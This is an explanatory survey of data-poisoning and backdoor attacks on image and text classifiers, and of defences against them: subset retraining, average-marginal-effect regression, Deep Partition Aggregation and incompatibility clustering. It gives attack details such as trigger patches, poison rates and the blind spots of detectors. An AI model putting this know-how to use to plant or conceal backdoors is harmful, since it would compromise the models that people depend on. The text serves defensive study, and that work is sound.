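# Finding poisoned training data by its effect across many trained models

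## Poisoned training data and how retraining can expose it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. People who train large models usually get some of their examples from the web or from users, which gives outsiders a chance to tamper with the data (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020). *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts the attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, and targeted poisoning makes it misclassify a few particular inputs. Backdoor poisoning leaves the model working normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker chose.

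In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that did well on the user's own validation images but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. The attacker in that work trained the model, but other researchers showed in the same year that an attacker needs only access to the data and can succeed with far fewer altered examples.

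### A red square on 500 photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built a simple backdoor into it. They pasted a small red square on a random 1% of the training images (500 of 50,000) and changed the labels of those images to class 0, airplane. A frog with a red square on it, for example, is now labeled as an airplane. Only the square explains that label, and it is easy for a model to learn. After training, the attacker can put the square on any picture and the model will tend to answer "airplane".

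The 500 altered images are the poisoned examples, the square is the trigger, and the learned link from square to airplane is the backdoor. In Khaddaj and colleagues' description of the attack, the attacker splits the training set S into a clean part S_C and a part S_P that is at most a fraction α of S, then applies a trigger function τ to get P = τ(S_P). The victim trains a model on S_C ∪ P. The attack works if the model gives the attacker's label on new inputs with the trigger added by τ and performs about as well on ordinary inputs as a model trained on S.

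Two measurements test those conditions. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once the trigger is added. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports an attack success rate of about 90% with only 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy stayed at 92–93%, the same as without poison, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have alerted the model's owner.

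Papers measure attack success slightly differently. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, count a success only when the model classifies the clean version of an image correctly and the triggered version wrongly. Khaddaj and colleagues instead report accuracy on triggered images against their true labels, so a low number means a strong attack. The minimum is about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the attacker's class.

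The poison rate, the fraction of the data that the attacker has altered, needs the same care because papers divide by different totals. Tran and colleagues poisoned 250 images, which is 5% of one class but 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Rates can also make an attack sound more laborious than it is. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which roughly 100 examples were enough to attack a web-scale dataset. Poisoning also works on models of source code, for which *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate at a poison rate of 1%.

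The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack because it changes the labels of the examples it alters. A person looking through the images labelled as airplanes might notice the frogs. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. The attacker puts the trigger only on real airplanes, which a model can learn to recognise without relying on the square. Goldblum and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which the attacker first distorts the airplanes slightly towards other classes, making them harder to learn from their content, and then adds the trigger. The resulting attack is weaker than a dirty-label attack for the same number of images. In experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, one dirty-label attack at a poison rate of 1.5% reduced accuracy on triggered images to 19.9%. A clean-label attack reduced it to 75.6% at the same rate and to 41.9% at 5%. Accuracy on clean images was between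 86% and 88% in every case.

### What the defender knows

Jin and colleagues define a strict setting in which the defender receives only the poisoned dataset, without the trigger, a list or count of the altered examples, or a separate batch of data known to be clean. The attacker may have altered any share of the dataset below one half. The defender must remove examples so that training on the rest produces nearly the same model as training on the clean part alone.

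The defender has two advantages. They can examine the whole training set, including the labels, and they control the training, so they can retrain on any part of the data as often as the budget allows.

Many detectors need more than this. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples as an input. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, start from a wrong prediction and look for the training examples behind it. This suits an investigation after an incident, but someone must already have seen the backdoor cause an error. SCAn, an earlier method they compare theirs with, requires a set of clean data. Results obtained with such help are weak evidence of how well a method would work without it.

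### Why the raw images give so little away

Searching a dataset for outliers, images that look unlike the rest of their class, may not reveal the poisoned ones. When Tran and colleagues tried it on a class of 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones, the two groups overlapped too much to separate. They also switched off data augmentation (the random flips and shifts that training software applies to images) so that the trigger always sat in the same place, but the signal was still too weak.

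A small patch changes an image much less than clean images already differ from one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and a three-by-three patch covers nine of them. Two clean photographs of airplanes differ by far more than that in the colour of the sky alone. Tran and colleagues prove that their kind of outlier search succeeds if the squared distance between the average clean example and the average poisoned one is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. For 500 poisoned images among 5,500, that comes to a distance of about eight standard deviations. A nine-pixel patch moves the average image much less than this, although the search could still succeed because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An attacker can also make outlier searches harder, for instance by placing the poisoned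 inputs close to one another so that none of them looks isolated.

A model-internal detector trains one model on the whole suspect dataset and examines that model's activations, gradients or weights instead of the pixels. Training amplifies any feature that helps predict the labels, including the trigger, so poisoned examples may be detectable inside the model even though they don't stand out as images.

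### From one model to many

Inspecting a single trained model, however closely, can show that it learned something but gives only indirect evidence about which training examples were responsible. The direct way to find out is to remove examples, retrain the model and see what changes.

Lin and colleagues treat this as a randomised experiment, like a drug trial. Each training example is a treatment, and chance decides which subset models (models trained on part of the data) receive it. The effect of an example on some output is the average output of the models trained with it minus the average output of those trained without it. Because each example is assigned randomly and independently, the influence of the other examples averages out over enough models, and the same models can be used to estimate the effect of every example.

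Khaddaj and colleagues did this for the red square. They trained 100,000 copies of ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, usually give or take a dozen or so, and the experiment relied on this variation. For a given image, they took the models that had trained on exactly k poisoned images but not on that image, and averaged their outputs on it. As k increased, the average output moved steadily towards the attacker's label on images with the red square but did not change on clean images.

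Leaving out one example at a time fails to expose the poison because each poisoned image is redundant while the others are present. Removing one from the full set has almost no effect, even though the group is wholly responsible for the backdoor. Lin and colleagues put 50 poisoned images into CIFAR-10 and tracked the score that models gave to the attacker's label on a triggered test image. They could discard up to half of the training data at random, poison included, without affecting the score. It changed only on smaller subsets, between roughly 10% and 50% of the data. The experiment therefore has to shrink the data until the backdoor is close to failing. The subset size at which this happens depends on the number of poisoned examples, which the defender does not know, so Lin and colleagues draw subsets of many different sizes.

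(Why, then, did half-size subsets work for the red square, with 250 poisoned images still in them? Probably because of the choice of output. Lin and colleagues use a score that cannot go above one. Khaddaj and colleagues use a margin, the lead of one label over its rivals, and a margin can keep growing after the prediction has flipped.)

Retraining identifies a cause but cannot by itself show that the cause is malicious. Pictures of a rare dog breed behave much like red squares, since adding a few rapidly improves the model on that breed. Every method in this family therefore needs a further assumption about how poison differs from ordinary data that is rare and useful.

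### What has to stay the same for an effect to persist

Persistence across models means that a group of examples has the same effect in every separately trained model whose training data includes it. The strength of this evidence depends on how the models differ.

The subset models in these experiments differ only in their random draw of data and in the randomness of training. They have the same architecture and share much of their data, since two random halves of a dataset have, on average, half of their examples in common. An effect that recurs across them is not an accident of a single training run, but it could still be specific to that architecture.

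Training on disjoint parts of the data removes the overlap. Jin and colleagues divide the data into clusters, train one model on each, and have the models vote on the clusters. A model votes for a cluster if it classifies more than half of it correctly, and its vote is weighted in proportion to the size of the cluster it was trained on. What a model learns from one clean cluster should carry over to another. But training on clean images of frogs and airplanes would not lead a model to call a frog with a red square an airplane, so a poisoned cluster should lose the vote.

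Changing the network itself is a much harder test. This can mean using a different architecture or, when someone adapts an existing model to a new task, a different base model. Goldblum and colleagues report that simple triggers such as a patch work on whatever model the victim trains. Clean-label attacks transfer less well, and work best when the attacker has designed them on a stand-in model whose architecture closely resembles the victim's. The same images can therefore affect one network strongly and another weakly, which is a problem for a defender who hopes to save money by training thousands of small models in place of one large one.

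Most published methods test only whether a poison's effect persists across models trained on random subsets or disjoint parts of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues use ResNet-9 throughout, and Jin and colleagues use only PreActResNet-18 in their main experiments. Lin and colleagues use a different architecture for each task, so the subset models within any one experiment have the same architecture.

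### How to score a detector

A detector typically gives each training example a suspicion score. Suppose two poisoned examples score 9 and 5, and four clean ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1. If the defender removes the two highest-scoring examples, 9 and 7, one of them is poisoned, so precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) is 50%. Recall (the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags) is also 50%, because the other poisoned example remains. Removing the three highest-scoring examples raises recall to 100% and precision to 67%.

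AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one. The six examples form eight pairs of one poisoned and one clean example. The poisoned example scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 5 and the clean example scores 7, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. Random scores would give 50%.

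A high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when poison is rare. Suppose the 500 red squares again all land among the 5,000 highest scores, mixed at random with 4,500 clean images. The AUROC is about 95%, but nine in ten images in that group are clean, and a defender who wants to remove all the poison must discard them too.

A detection method with high precision can still miss much of the poison. With 50 red-square images in CIFAR-10 and subset models trained from scratch, Lin and colleagues reached a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 54.4%, averaged over several wrong predictions. For a typical prediction, they missed about 23 of the 50 poisoned images. In their test of subset sizes, the attack stayed at full strength when models were trained on a random half of this dataset, which had only about 25 poisoned images. The comparison with the 23 missed images is rough, because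 that half also had fewer clean images to counteract the poison. Still, a defender would need to retrain on the remaining data and measure the attack success rate again before trusting the result.

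## Training many models on parts of the data: random subsets and shards

Researchers began judging training data by retraining early on with spam filters, because a filter trains quickly and strangers write much of its data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns how strongly each word points to spam. They wrote spam emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, and a filter trained on these emails treated ordinary words as signs of spam. Adding enough attack emails to make up 1% of the training set was enough to make the filter useless.

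Nelson and colleagues' defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests one email at a time. The defender draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random, trains the filter on the 20 with and without the suspect email, and counts the extra mistakes on the validation emails. The defender repeats this for five draws and rejects the email if the average damage is large. In experiments that Nelson and colleagues call preliminary, every attack email reduced the average number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8, while harmless spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those two numbers caught all the attack emails without a false alarm. The small training set helps because adding one email to 20 can visibly change a filter, while adding one to 10,000 probably can't.

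The same test failed against attackers who wanted to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They filled their spam with words likely to appear in that email, and the damage barely showed on the validation emails. The test would also miss a backdoor, since a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, used many models to clean the training data for anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to accept it as normal. Cretu and colleagues cut 300 hours of traffic into 100 three-hour slices, trained a "micro-model" on each, and had the micro-models vote on every packet from the next 100 hours. They discarded packets that too many micro-models labeled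 abnormal and trained the final detector on the rest. On three servers, a detector called Anagram caught none of the test attacks when trained on raw traffic and all of them when trained on cleaned traffic. False alarms stayed below 0.4%.

The vote works only if an attack is confined to a few slices of time, because micro-models trained on slices containing the attack accept it as normal. With the threshold at 35% abnormal votes, an attack present in 65% or more of the slices can pass the vote. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every slice, the detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that separate organisations share their models of abnormal traffic, because they thought few attackers could saturate every organisation's data at once.

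### The average marginal effect

Lin and colleagues choose their subsets at random, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading the poison over time. They also measure one particular output instead of overall accuracy. Let U(S) be that output for a model trained on the subset S. It might be the score, between 0 and 1, that the model gives to "airplane" on one photograph of a frog with a red square. The average marginal effect (AME) of a training example n is

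AME_n = E[U(S ∪ {n}) − U(S)],

where E means the average over random subsets S that do not contain n. To draw a subset, Lin and colleagues first draw an inclusion probability p, then include each of the other examples with probability p.

In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, three training examples matter, and U is 1 if the subset contains at least two of them and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of the three from the full dataset doesn't change U. But in a random subset, adding one of them changes U whenever exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.095 when p is 0.95. When they train models from scratch, Lin and colleagues draw p from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which would give each of the three examples an AME of 0.4.

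If p can instead take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the average becomes exactly 1/3. That is the example's Shapley value, which in game theory is a member's share of a team's payoff. Three interchangeable examples produce a payoff of 1, so each receives a third. The average equals the Shapley value in general, because drawing p uniformly makes every subset size equally likely, and the Shapley value is the average marginal contribution with equal weight on each size. Computing it exactly would require training a model on every possible subset, or 2^N models for N examples.

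### From trained models to a list of suspects

Lin and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the first, which takes more compute but runs only once, the defender trains M subset models and records which examples went into each. In the second, which is repeated for each suspicious prediction, the defender runs the misclassified test input through all M models and records the score each one gives to the wrong label.

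Table X records which examples were in each subset, with M rows, one per model, and N columns, one per training example. Apart from a constant scaling factor, an entry is 1/p if the example was in the subset and −1/(1 − p) if it was not. At p = 0.2, the two values are 5 and −1.25. These values make the average entry zero whatever p is (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0). If the entries were +1 and −1 instead, a row drawn at p = 0.8 would be mostly +1s, and the columns would be correlated. With the rescaled entries the columns are uncorrelated, and Lin and colleagues prove that the best linear fit of the scores to the table gives each example a coefficient equal to its AME times a known constant.

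An ordinary regression can't find that fit when there are fewer models than examples, because many different sets of coefficients match the scores perfectly. Lin and colleagues therefore use LASSO, a regression that adds a charge for every non-zero coefficient. It chooses the coefficients β to minimise

Σ (y_m − β · X_m)² + λ Σ |β_n|,

where y_m is the score from model m and X_m is that model's row in the table. The second term sets most coefficients to exactly zero. This suits the problem if only a few examples, k out of N, have an appreciable effect on the output. Cross-validation, which tests each fit on models held out from it, sets the size of λ.

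Lin and colleagues also tried simply comparing the average scores of the models trained with and without each example. On CIFAR-10 with 50 red squares, this method had a precision of 28.5%, against 88.3% for LASSO at the same recall of 60.9%. The influence of the other examples had evidently not averaged out, even with 12,500 models.

To decide which coefficients are large enough to make their examples suspects, Lin and colleagues compare each example's coefficient with that of a decoy column, called a knockoff. The defender fills the decoy column by the same kind of random draw as the example's own column but never uses it to choose training data, so any coefficient LASSO gives it is due to chance. They find the largest margin by which any decoy's coefficient exceeds its example's, and accept only examples whose coefficients exceed their decoys' by more than that. In the red-square experiment,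 this raised precision from 88.3% to 96.9% and lowered recall from 60.9% to 54.4%.

### How many models it takes

Lin and colleagues train M = c · k · log₂(N) models, where c is a constant they set by experiment. Their proof bounds the error in the estimated effects by a multiple of √(k log N / M), so M has to grow in proportion to k log N to keep the bound fixed. Informally, picking out one image among 50,000 takes about 16 yes-or-no answers, so listing k images takes at most about 16 · k answers, and each trained model supplies a limited amount of that information.

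For the 50 red squares, log₂(50,000) is about 15.6, so k · log₂(N) is about 780, and with c = 16 the total is roughly 12,500 models. At the training time of 108.5 seconds that Lin and colleagues report, training them one after another would take about 16 days. Doubling the dataset to 100,000 images would add only 800 models, but doubling the number of poisoned images would double the number of models. For the 500 red squares in the experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, the formula with c = 16 gives about 125,000 models, more than twice the number of images in the dataset.

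Fine-tuning produces each model faster than training from scratch. The defender takes a model already trained on all the data and trains it briefly on each subset, which took 7.9 seconds per model. However, the starting model already has the backdoor and loses it only when nearly all the poison is missing from the subset, so Lin and colleagues use inclusion probabilities from 0.01 to 0.5 for fine-tuning. The measurements are also noisier than with training from scratch. With 20 red squares and about 2,500 models, recall was 58.8% after training from scratch but 0.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed about 15,000 models to reach 64.8%.

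Testing whole sources instead of single examples also reduces the number of models needed. Lin and colleagues grouped the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, into 5,025 sources by web address and poisoned five of them. With c = 12, the formula gives only about 740 models. They also tried two levels of grouping on Amazon book reviews, with 307,159 users in about 300 groups, and poisoned 15 users in two of the groups. With 1,588 models, they first found the poisoned groups and then the users inside them, at close to 100% precision and 60% recall. Without the grouping, they identified no users with the same number of models. An attacker with accounts spread over many groups would presumably remove much of that advantage.

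### What the experiments caught

The main experiments covered several kinds of data and attack. In Poison Frogs, a clean-label attack, the attacker makes invisibly small changes to correctly labelled images, and the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network. For EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attacker copied one writer's digits and gave them all the same label. The trigger was a watermark for ImageNet and a neutral sentence for book reviews. The numbers of models in the table were calculated from the formula and the reported values of c.

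| Data and attack | Units tested (poisoned) | Subset models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Poison Frogs | 4,960 images (10) | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, red square, from scratch | 50,000 images (50) | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, red square, fine-tuned | 50,000 images (50) | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, red square, from scratch | 49,970 images (20) | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
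| CIFAR-10, red square, fine-tuned | 49,970 images (20) | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| EMNIST, wrong labels | 3,578 writers (10) | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet, watermark | 5,025 web sources (5) | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Book reviews, trigger sentence | 1,000 user groups (11) | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Precision is above 95% in every row, so nearly everything flagged as suspect was poisoned. Recall is lower, particularly for the red squares. The book-review result is good but doesn't demonstrate the saving from sparsity, because that experiment used more models than there were sources to test.

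Lin and colleagues compared these results with those of two detectors that need only one trained model. SCAn clusters the activations in the model's last hidden layer with the help of clean data, 10% of the dataset by default. It had very low precision on both red-square datasets. Its developers say it needs at least 50 poisoned examples to work robustly. On EMNIST and ImageNet, which had 6,600 and 100 poisoned examples, SCAn had perfect precision and recall, compared with the 79% and 78% recall in the table.

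SCAn also can't separate one attack from another. When Lin and colleagues added three triggers to CIFAR-10, with 20 images for each, SCAn grouped nearly all the poisoned images together, along with many clean ones. Given an error caused by one trigger, the AME method picked out that trigger's images with precision between 96% and 98% and recall between 65% and 90%.

Representer Points, the other detector, scores a training example by how similar its activations are to those of the misclassified input, multiplied by a weight for the example's importance to the model. With its default setting, it failed on both red-square datasets. Lin and colleagues then tuned the setting separately for each attack, using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned. At the same recall as the AME method, the tuned version had a precision of 99.9% for 50 red squares, slightly better than AME's 96.9% with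 12,500 retrained models. For 20 red squares, its precision was 68.9%, compared with 95.3% for AME. The best setting for one attack gave poor results on the other, and a real defender could not tune it this way because they would not know which examples were poisoned.

### What the defender has to know

The algorithm's only inputs are the number of models, the grid of inclusion probabilities and the suspicious prediction, so a defender can run it without knowing the trigger or k, the number of poisoned examples. However, the formula for the number of models contains k. Lin and colleagues knew k because they had carried out the attacks themselves, but a defender would have to guess it, and a guess that is too low means training too few models. When Lin and colleagues tested the method with too few models and the decoys in place, precision stayed high and recall fell. A low guess therefore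 mostly causes the method to miss poisoned examples, and few clean examples are wrongly flagged.

Knowing k would also help in choosing p. Using only p = 0.2 worked well for 50 red squares but not for 20. With p fixed at 0.5 (a random half of the data) and about 6,200 models, recall for the 50 red squares was 3.2%. The grid of values for p makes up for not knowing k, but some of the models are trained at probabilities that turn out to be useless.

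The more serious limit is still that the method can't start until someone has seen the backdoor cause an error. (Khaddaj and colleagues get around this by fitting a linear formula, called a datamodel, to the models' outputs on each of the training images.)

Once the subset models exist, a defender can investigate errors as users report them. For ImageNet, running 40 test images through all the models took 22 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the regression. But errors unrelated to an attack also have causes in the training data. When Lin and colleagues investigated ordinary ImageNet predictions, the method often selected training photographs with a similar colour, blur or texture, and some showed the same place from another angle. Somebody still has to look at the selected images and decide whether they are an attack.

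### Shards that outvote the poison

A defender who only wants correct predictions may not need to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into shards that share no examples, train one model on each shard and return the class with the most votes. To choose an image's shard, they add up its pixel values, divide the sum by the number of shards and take the remainder. The shard depends only on the image, so inserting a new image cannot move any other image to a different shard. They also sort the images within each shard and fix the random seed, so an unchanged shard always produces the same model.

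The guarantee given by Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) can be derived by counting votes. Suppose there are 250 shards, and for a test image 140 models vote "frog", 90 vote "airplane" and 20 vote for other classes. An attacker who inserts one image changes one shard and therefore at most one vote. The most damaging change turns a vote for frog into a vote for airplane, which reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 insertions the vote is at worst 116 to 114, and frog still wins. After 25 it can be 115 to 115. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class with the lower number, and airplane is class 0, so the guarantee covers 24 insertions. If the leading class had the lower number, the guarantee would cover 25.

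In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the strongest rival has n₂, the prediction is safe from up to (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2 changes, rounded down, where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This holds regardless of how the poisoned images look or what the models learn from them, because the calculation assumes that the attacker completely controls every model whose shard contains a poisoned image.

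Levine and Feizi count each insertion or deletion as one change. Altering an existing image counts as two, because the original disappears from one shard and the altered version may land in another. A guarantee against 24 changes therefore covers only 12 altered images. The 500 red squares amount to 1,000 changes, but even if all 250 models agreed, the guarantee would cover at most 125. The vote might still resist the attack without a guarantee, since each shard would contain only about two red squares.

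The guarantee also applies to test images with the attacker's trigger on them, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not work on models trained without poison. If a red square alone could make a clean model classify an image as an airplane, protecting the training data would not help.

None of this identifies the poisoned images. A model may be outvoted because its shard was poisoned or because it is inaccurate. With 250 shards of CIFAR-10, the average model classified only 35.17% of clean test images correctly, so disagreement was normal. Even if the defender identified a poisoned shard, they would still have to find the poison among about 200 images. The defender also can't tell from the votes how much poison there is. They can know that a prediction is safe from up to 24 changes, but not whether the attacker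 made more.

### The price in accuracy

More shards allow a larger lead but leave less data for each model. DPA correctly classified 70.16% of clean CIFAR-10 test images with 50 shards of about 1,000 images each, 55.65% with 250 shards, and 44.52% with 1,000 shards. Tran and colleagues trained networks with a different architecture on the whole dataset, and those reached 92–93%.

Levine and Feizi summarise the protection as the largest number of changes to the training set for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 that was nine changes with 50 shards and five with 250. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, and on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 of them, 1,200 shards still gave 95.85% accuracy and protection against 448 changes. Computing time is a minor concern by comparison, since the 50 CIFAR-10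 models took about a minute and a half each to train, or 75 minutes in total.

An attacker who can change labels but not images is easier to resist, because every model can learn visual features from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the shards. With 1,000 shards of CIFAR-10, this method gave 89.02% clean accuracy and protected at least half of the test images against 392 changed labels. This protection doesn't cover the red-square attack, which also changes the images.

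Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, cite results in which DPA certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned insertions and about 34% against 20. They compare this with methods that train on random, overlapping subsets and have guarantees that hold with high probability. Those methods certified less than 40% at 10 insertions and less than 25% at 20.

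Finite Aggregation, their own method, gets a stronger guarantee by reusing the data. Instead of 50 shards, the defender might make 200 smaller ones and train 200 models, each on four of the small shards. Each model still trains on a fiftieth of the data on average, and a poisoned image affects four models out of 200, the same proportion as one in 50. The guarantee is stronger because it takes into account how those four models vote. Suppose three vote for the frog and one already votes for the airplane. DPA's reasoning would assume that the attacker could reduce the frog's lead by eight votes, two for each model. But the attacker gains nothing from the model that already votes for the airplane, so the lead can shrink by at most six. Summing the worst cases over the small shards gives a guarantee at least as strong as DPA's.

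The improvement from Finite Aggregation is modest. Wang and colleagues report that it raises the certified share of CIFAR-10 by up to 3.87 percentage points with the same clean accuracy, but it requires training several times as many models. Better voting schemes may add little more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, both DPA and Finite Aggregation come within a constant factor of that limit when the models in the vote learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Large improvements would then have to come mainly from models that can learn CIFAR-10 from far fewer images.

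## Subsets that generalise only to themselves: incompatibility clustering

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) spreads the poisoned examples over many shards and relies on the models trained on clean shards to outvote the others. Jin and colleagues instead divide the training set so that the poisoned examples collect in as few parts as possible, then use models trained on all the parts to decide which examples to discard. The defender can then train one ordinary model on the cleaned dataset, which avoids most of DPA's loss of accuracy.

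The idea first appeared in *Provable Guarantees against Data Poisoning Using Self-Expansion and Compatibility* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021). The same researchers revised the definitions and tested many more attacks for the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023.

### The self-expansion error

Suppose a defender trains a model on a random quarter of a set of images and tests it on the whole set. If the images have a lot in common, a quarter of them will teach the model most of what it needs for the rest. If the set is a jumble, it won't. Jin and colleagues call the resulting error the self-expansion error. Their general definition involves a second set T, which may be empty:

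ε(S | T; α) = E[R(A(S′); S)].

Here S′ is a random fraction α of S ∪ T, A(S′) is the model trained on it, and R is that model's average loss on S, for example the share of S it misclassifies. E is the average over the random draw and the randomness of training. So ε(S | T; α) is the average error on S of a model trained on a random sample of S and T together. When T is empty, the notation shortens to ε(S; α).

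The defender samples because large networks can memorise. If α is 1 and training runs to the end, a network fits every training image, and the error is zero for any set, pure or mixed. The defender therefore has to hold some images back or stop training early.

Compatibility compares two of these errors. T is compatible with S if

ε(S | T; α) ≤ ε(S; α),

meaning that adding T to the pool does not make the model worse at S. T is incompatible with S if the inequality points the other way, so that adding T does not make the model better at S. A random fraction α of the larger pool still contains, on average, as many examples from S as before, so any change in the error comes from the examples of T. Clean photographs should be compatible with one another and incompatible with the red-square frogs. If adding T makes no difference at all, both definitions hold, and for the purposes of the proof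 the two sets count as incompatible.

### Why a mixed set cannot have the lowest error

Jin and colleagues prove that if clean and poisoned data are incompatible, a defender can separate them by looking for the subset with the lowest self-expansion error. Call that subset W and its error ε*. Suppose that W is a mixture of clean examples U and poisoned examples V. The error on W is the average of the errors on its two parts, weighted by their sizes:

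|W| ε* = |U| ε(U | V; α) + |V| ε(V | U; α).

Because U and V are incompatible, neither error on the right can go up when the other part leaves the pool. Therefore

|W| ε* ≥ |U| ε(U; α) + |V| ε(V; α).

Taken separately, the two parts have an average error of at most ε*, so at least one of them must be as good as W or better. This contradicts the assumption that W is the best.

For example, suppose W has 80 clean and 20 poisoned images, and a model trained on samples of W misclassifies 10% of the clean images and 30% of the poisoned ones. Its error on W is 14%. If the poisoned images don't help the model classify the clean ones, a model trained on samples of the 80 clean images alone has an error of at most 10% on them, which is lower than the mixture's 14%.

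If the incompatibility is strict in at least one direction, meaning that adding one part to the other does harm, every subset with the lowest error is pure. Without strictness, a mixture can tie with one of its parts, and the proof guarantees purity only for the smallest of the tied sets.

The proof needs incompatibility in both directions. If the example is changed so that the poison helps with the clean images, the error on the 80 clean images alone rises to 15%, while the error on the poisoned images alone stays at 30%. The mixture's error of 14% is then lower than that of either part, so the search would return the mixture. The argument would also fail if clean data helped with the poison, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data strengthens a backdoor.

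The incompatibility also has to be complete, meaning it holds between every subset of the clean data and every subset of the poison. Nobody knows in advance which examples will end up in W, and even if the clean data as a whole gained nothing from the poison as a whole, a particular group of clean images could still gain from it and form a winning mixture.

After finding W, the defender sets it aside and searches the remaining data, repeating this until every example belongs to a cluster. Under the theorem's conditions each cluster is pure, but the steps so far don't identify which clusters are poisoned.

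### Inverse Self-Paced Learning

Checking every subset of 50,000 images is impossible, so Jin and colleagues approximate the search with Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), an algorithm that looks for a low-error subset of a fixed size. It starts with S, all the data not yet assigned to a cluster, and a recorded loss of zero for each example. Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. **Sample.** Draw a random fraction α of the current subset. With α = 1/4, the first sample from CIFAR-10 has 12,500 images.
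2. **Train.** Train the model on this sample for a few passes, starting from the parameters it had at the end of the previous iteration.
3. **Smooth the losses.** Measure the model's loss on every example in S, including those outside the current subset, and update the record: L ← ηL + (1 − η) × new loss. With η = 0.9, an example with a recorded loss of 2 and a new loss of 1 moves to 1.9, so one unusual iteration can't throw it out.
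4. **Keep the lowest-loss fraction.** The new subset is the fraction β of S with the lowest recorded losses. An example that dropped out earlier can come back.
5. **Shrink.** Reduce β and repeat. To find the first of eight clusters, β goes from 3/8 to 2/8 to 1/8, so the subset shrinks from 18,750 images to 12,500 and then to 6,250.

ISPL starts with the full set and shrinks it to a small one, whereas ordinary self-paced learning starts with easy examples and adds harder ones as the model improves. The hope is that the process reinforces itself. A model that has just trained on a few red-square airplanes will have a low loss on the other red-square airplanes, so they tend to stay in the subset or leave it together.

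The subset could also become useless, for example by containing only images from a single class, which a model could classify perfectly by always giving the same answer. Jin and colleagues prevent this by always keeping a few of the best-fitting images from every class.

Jin and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if α = 1, η = 0 and each round of training finds the best possible fit. Under these conditions, the total loss it is designed to reduce never rises from one iteration to the next. However, the algorithm could still settle on a subset that is not the best one, and the proof does not cover the settings they used for CIFAR-10, which were α = 1/4 and η = 0.9.

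The fixed subset size creates a larger gap between the theorem and the algorithm. The proof compares a mixed set with smaller subsets of itself, but the algorithm searches only subsets of 6,250 images and therefore never makes this comparison. Many of the attacks in the experiments also used only 250 to 1,000 poisoned images, so any cluster that contains them must be mostly clean. In those cases, ISPL can at best concentrate the poison in one or two clusters and leave the others free of it.

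### The vote between clusters

The defender tells clean clusters from poisoned ones by training a model on each cluster and having the models vote on every cluster, with each vote weighted by the size of the model's training cluster. Suppose the clean clusters contain 30, 25 and 25 examples and the poisoned ones 12 and 8. The models trained on clean clusters vote for all three clean clusters and against the two poisoned ones. In the worst case, the models trained on poisoned clusters vote only for the two poisoned clusters. Each clean cluster then receives 30 + 25 + 25 = 80 of the 100 votes, and each poisoned cluster receives 12 + 8 = 20. The defender keeps the clusters with more than half of the votes.

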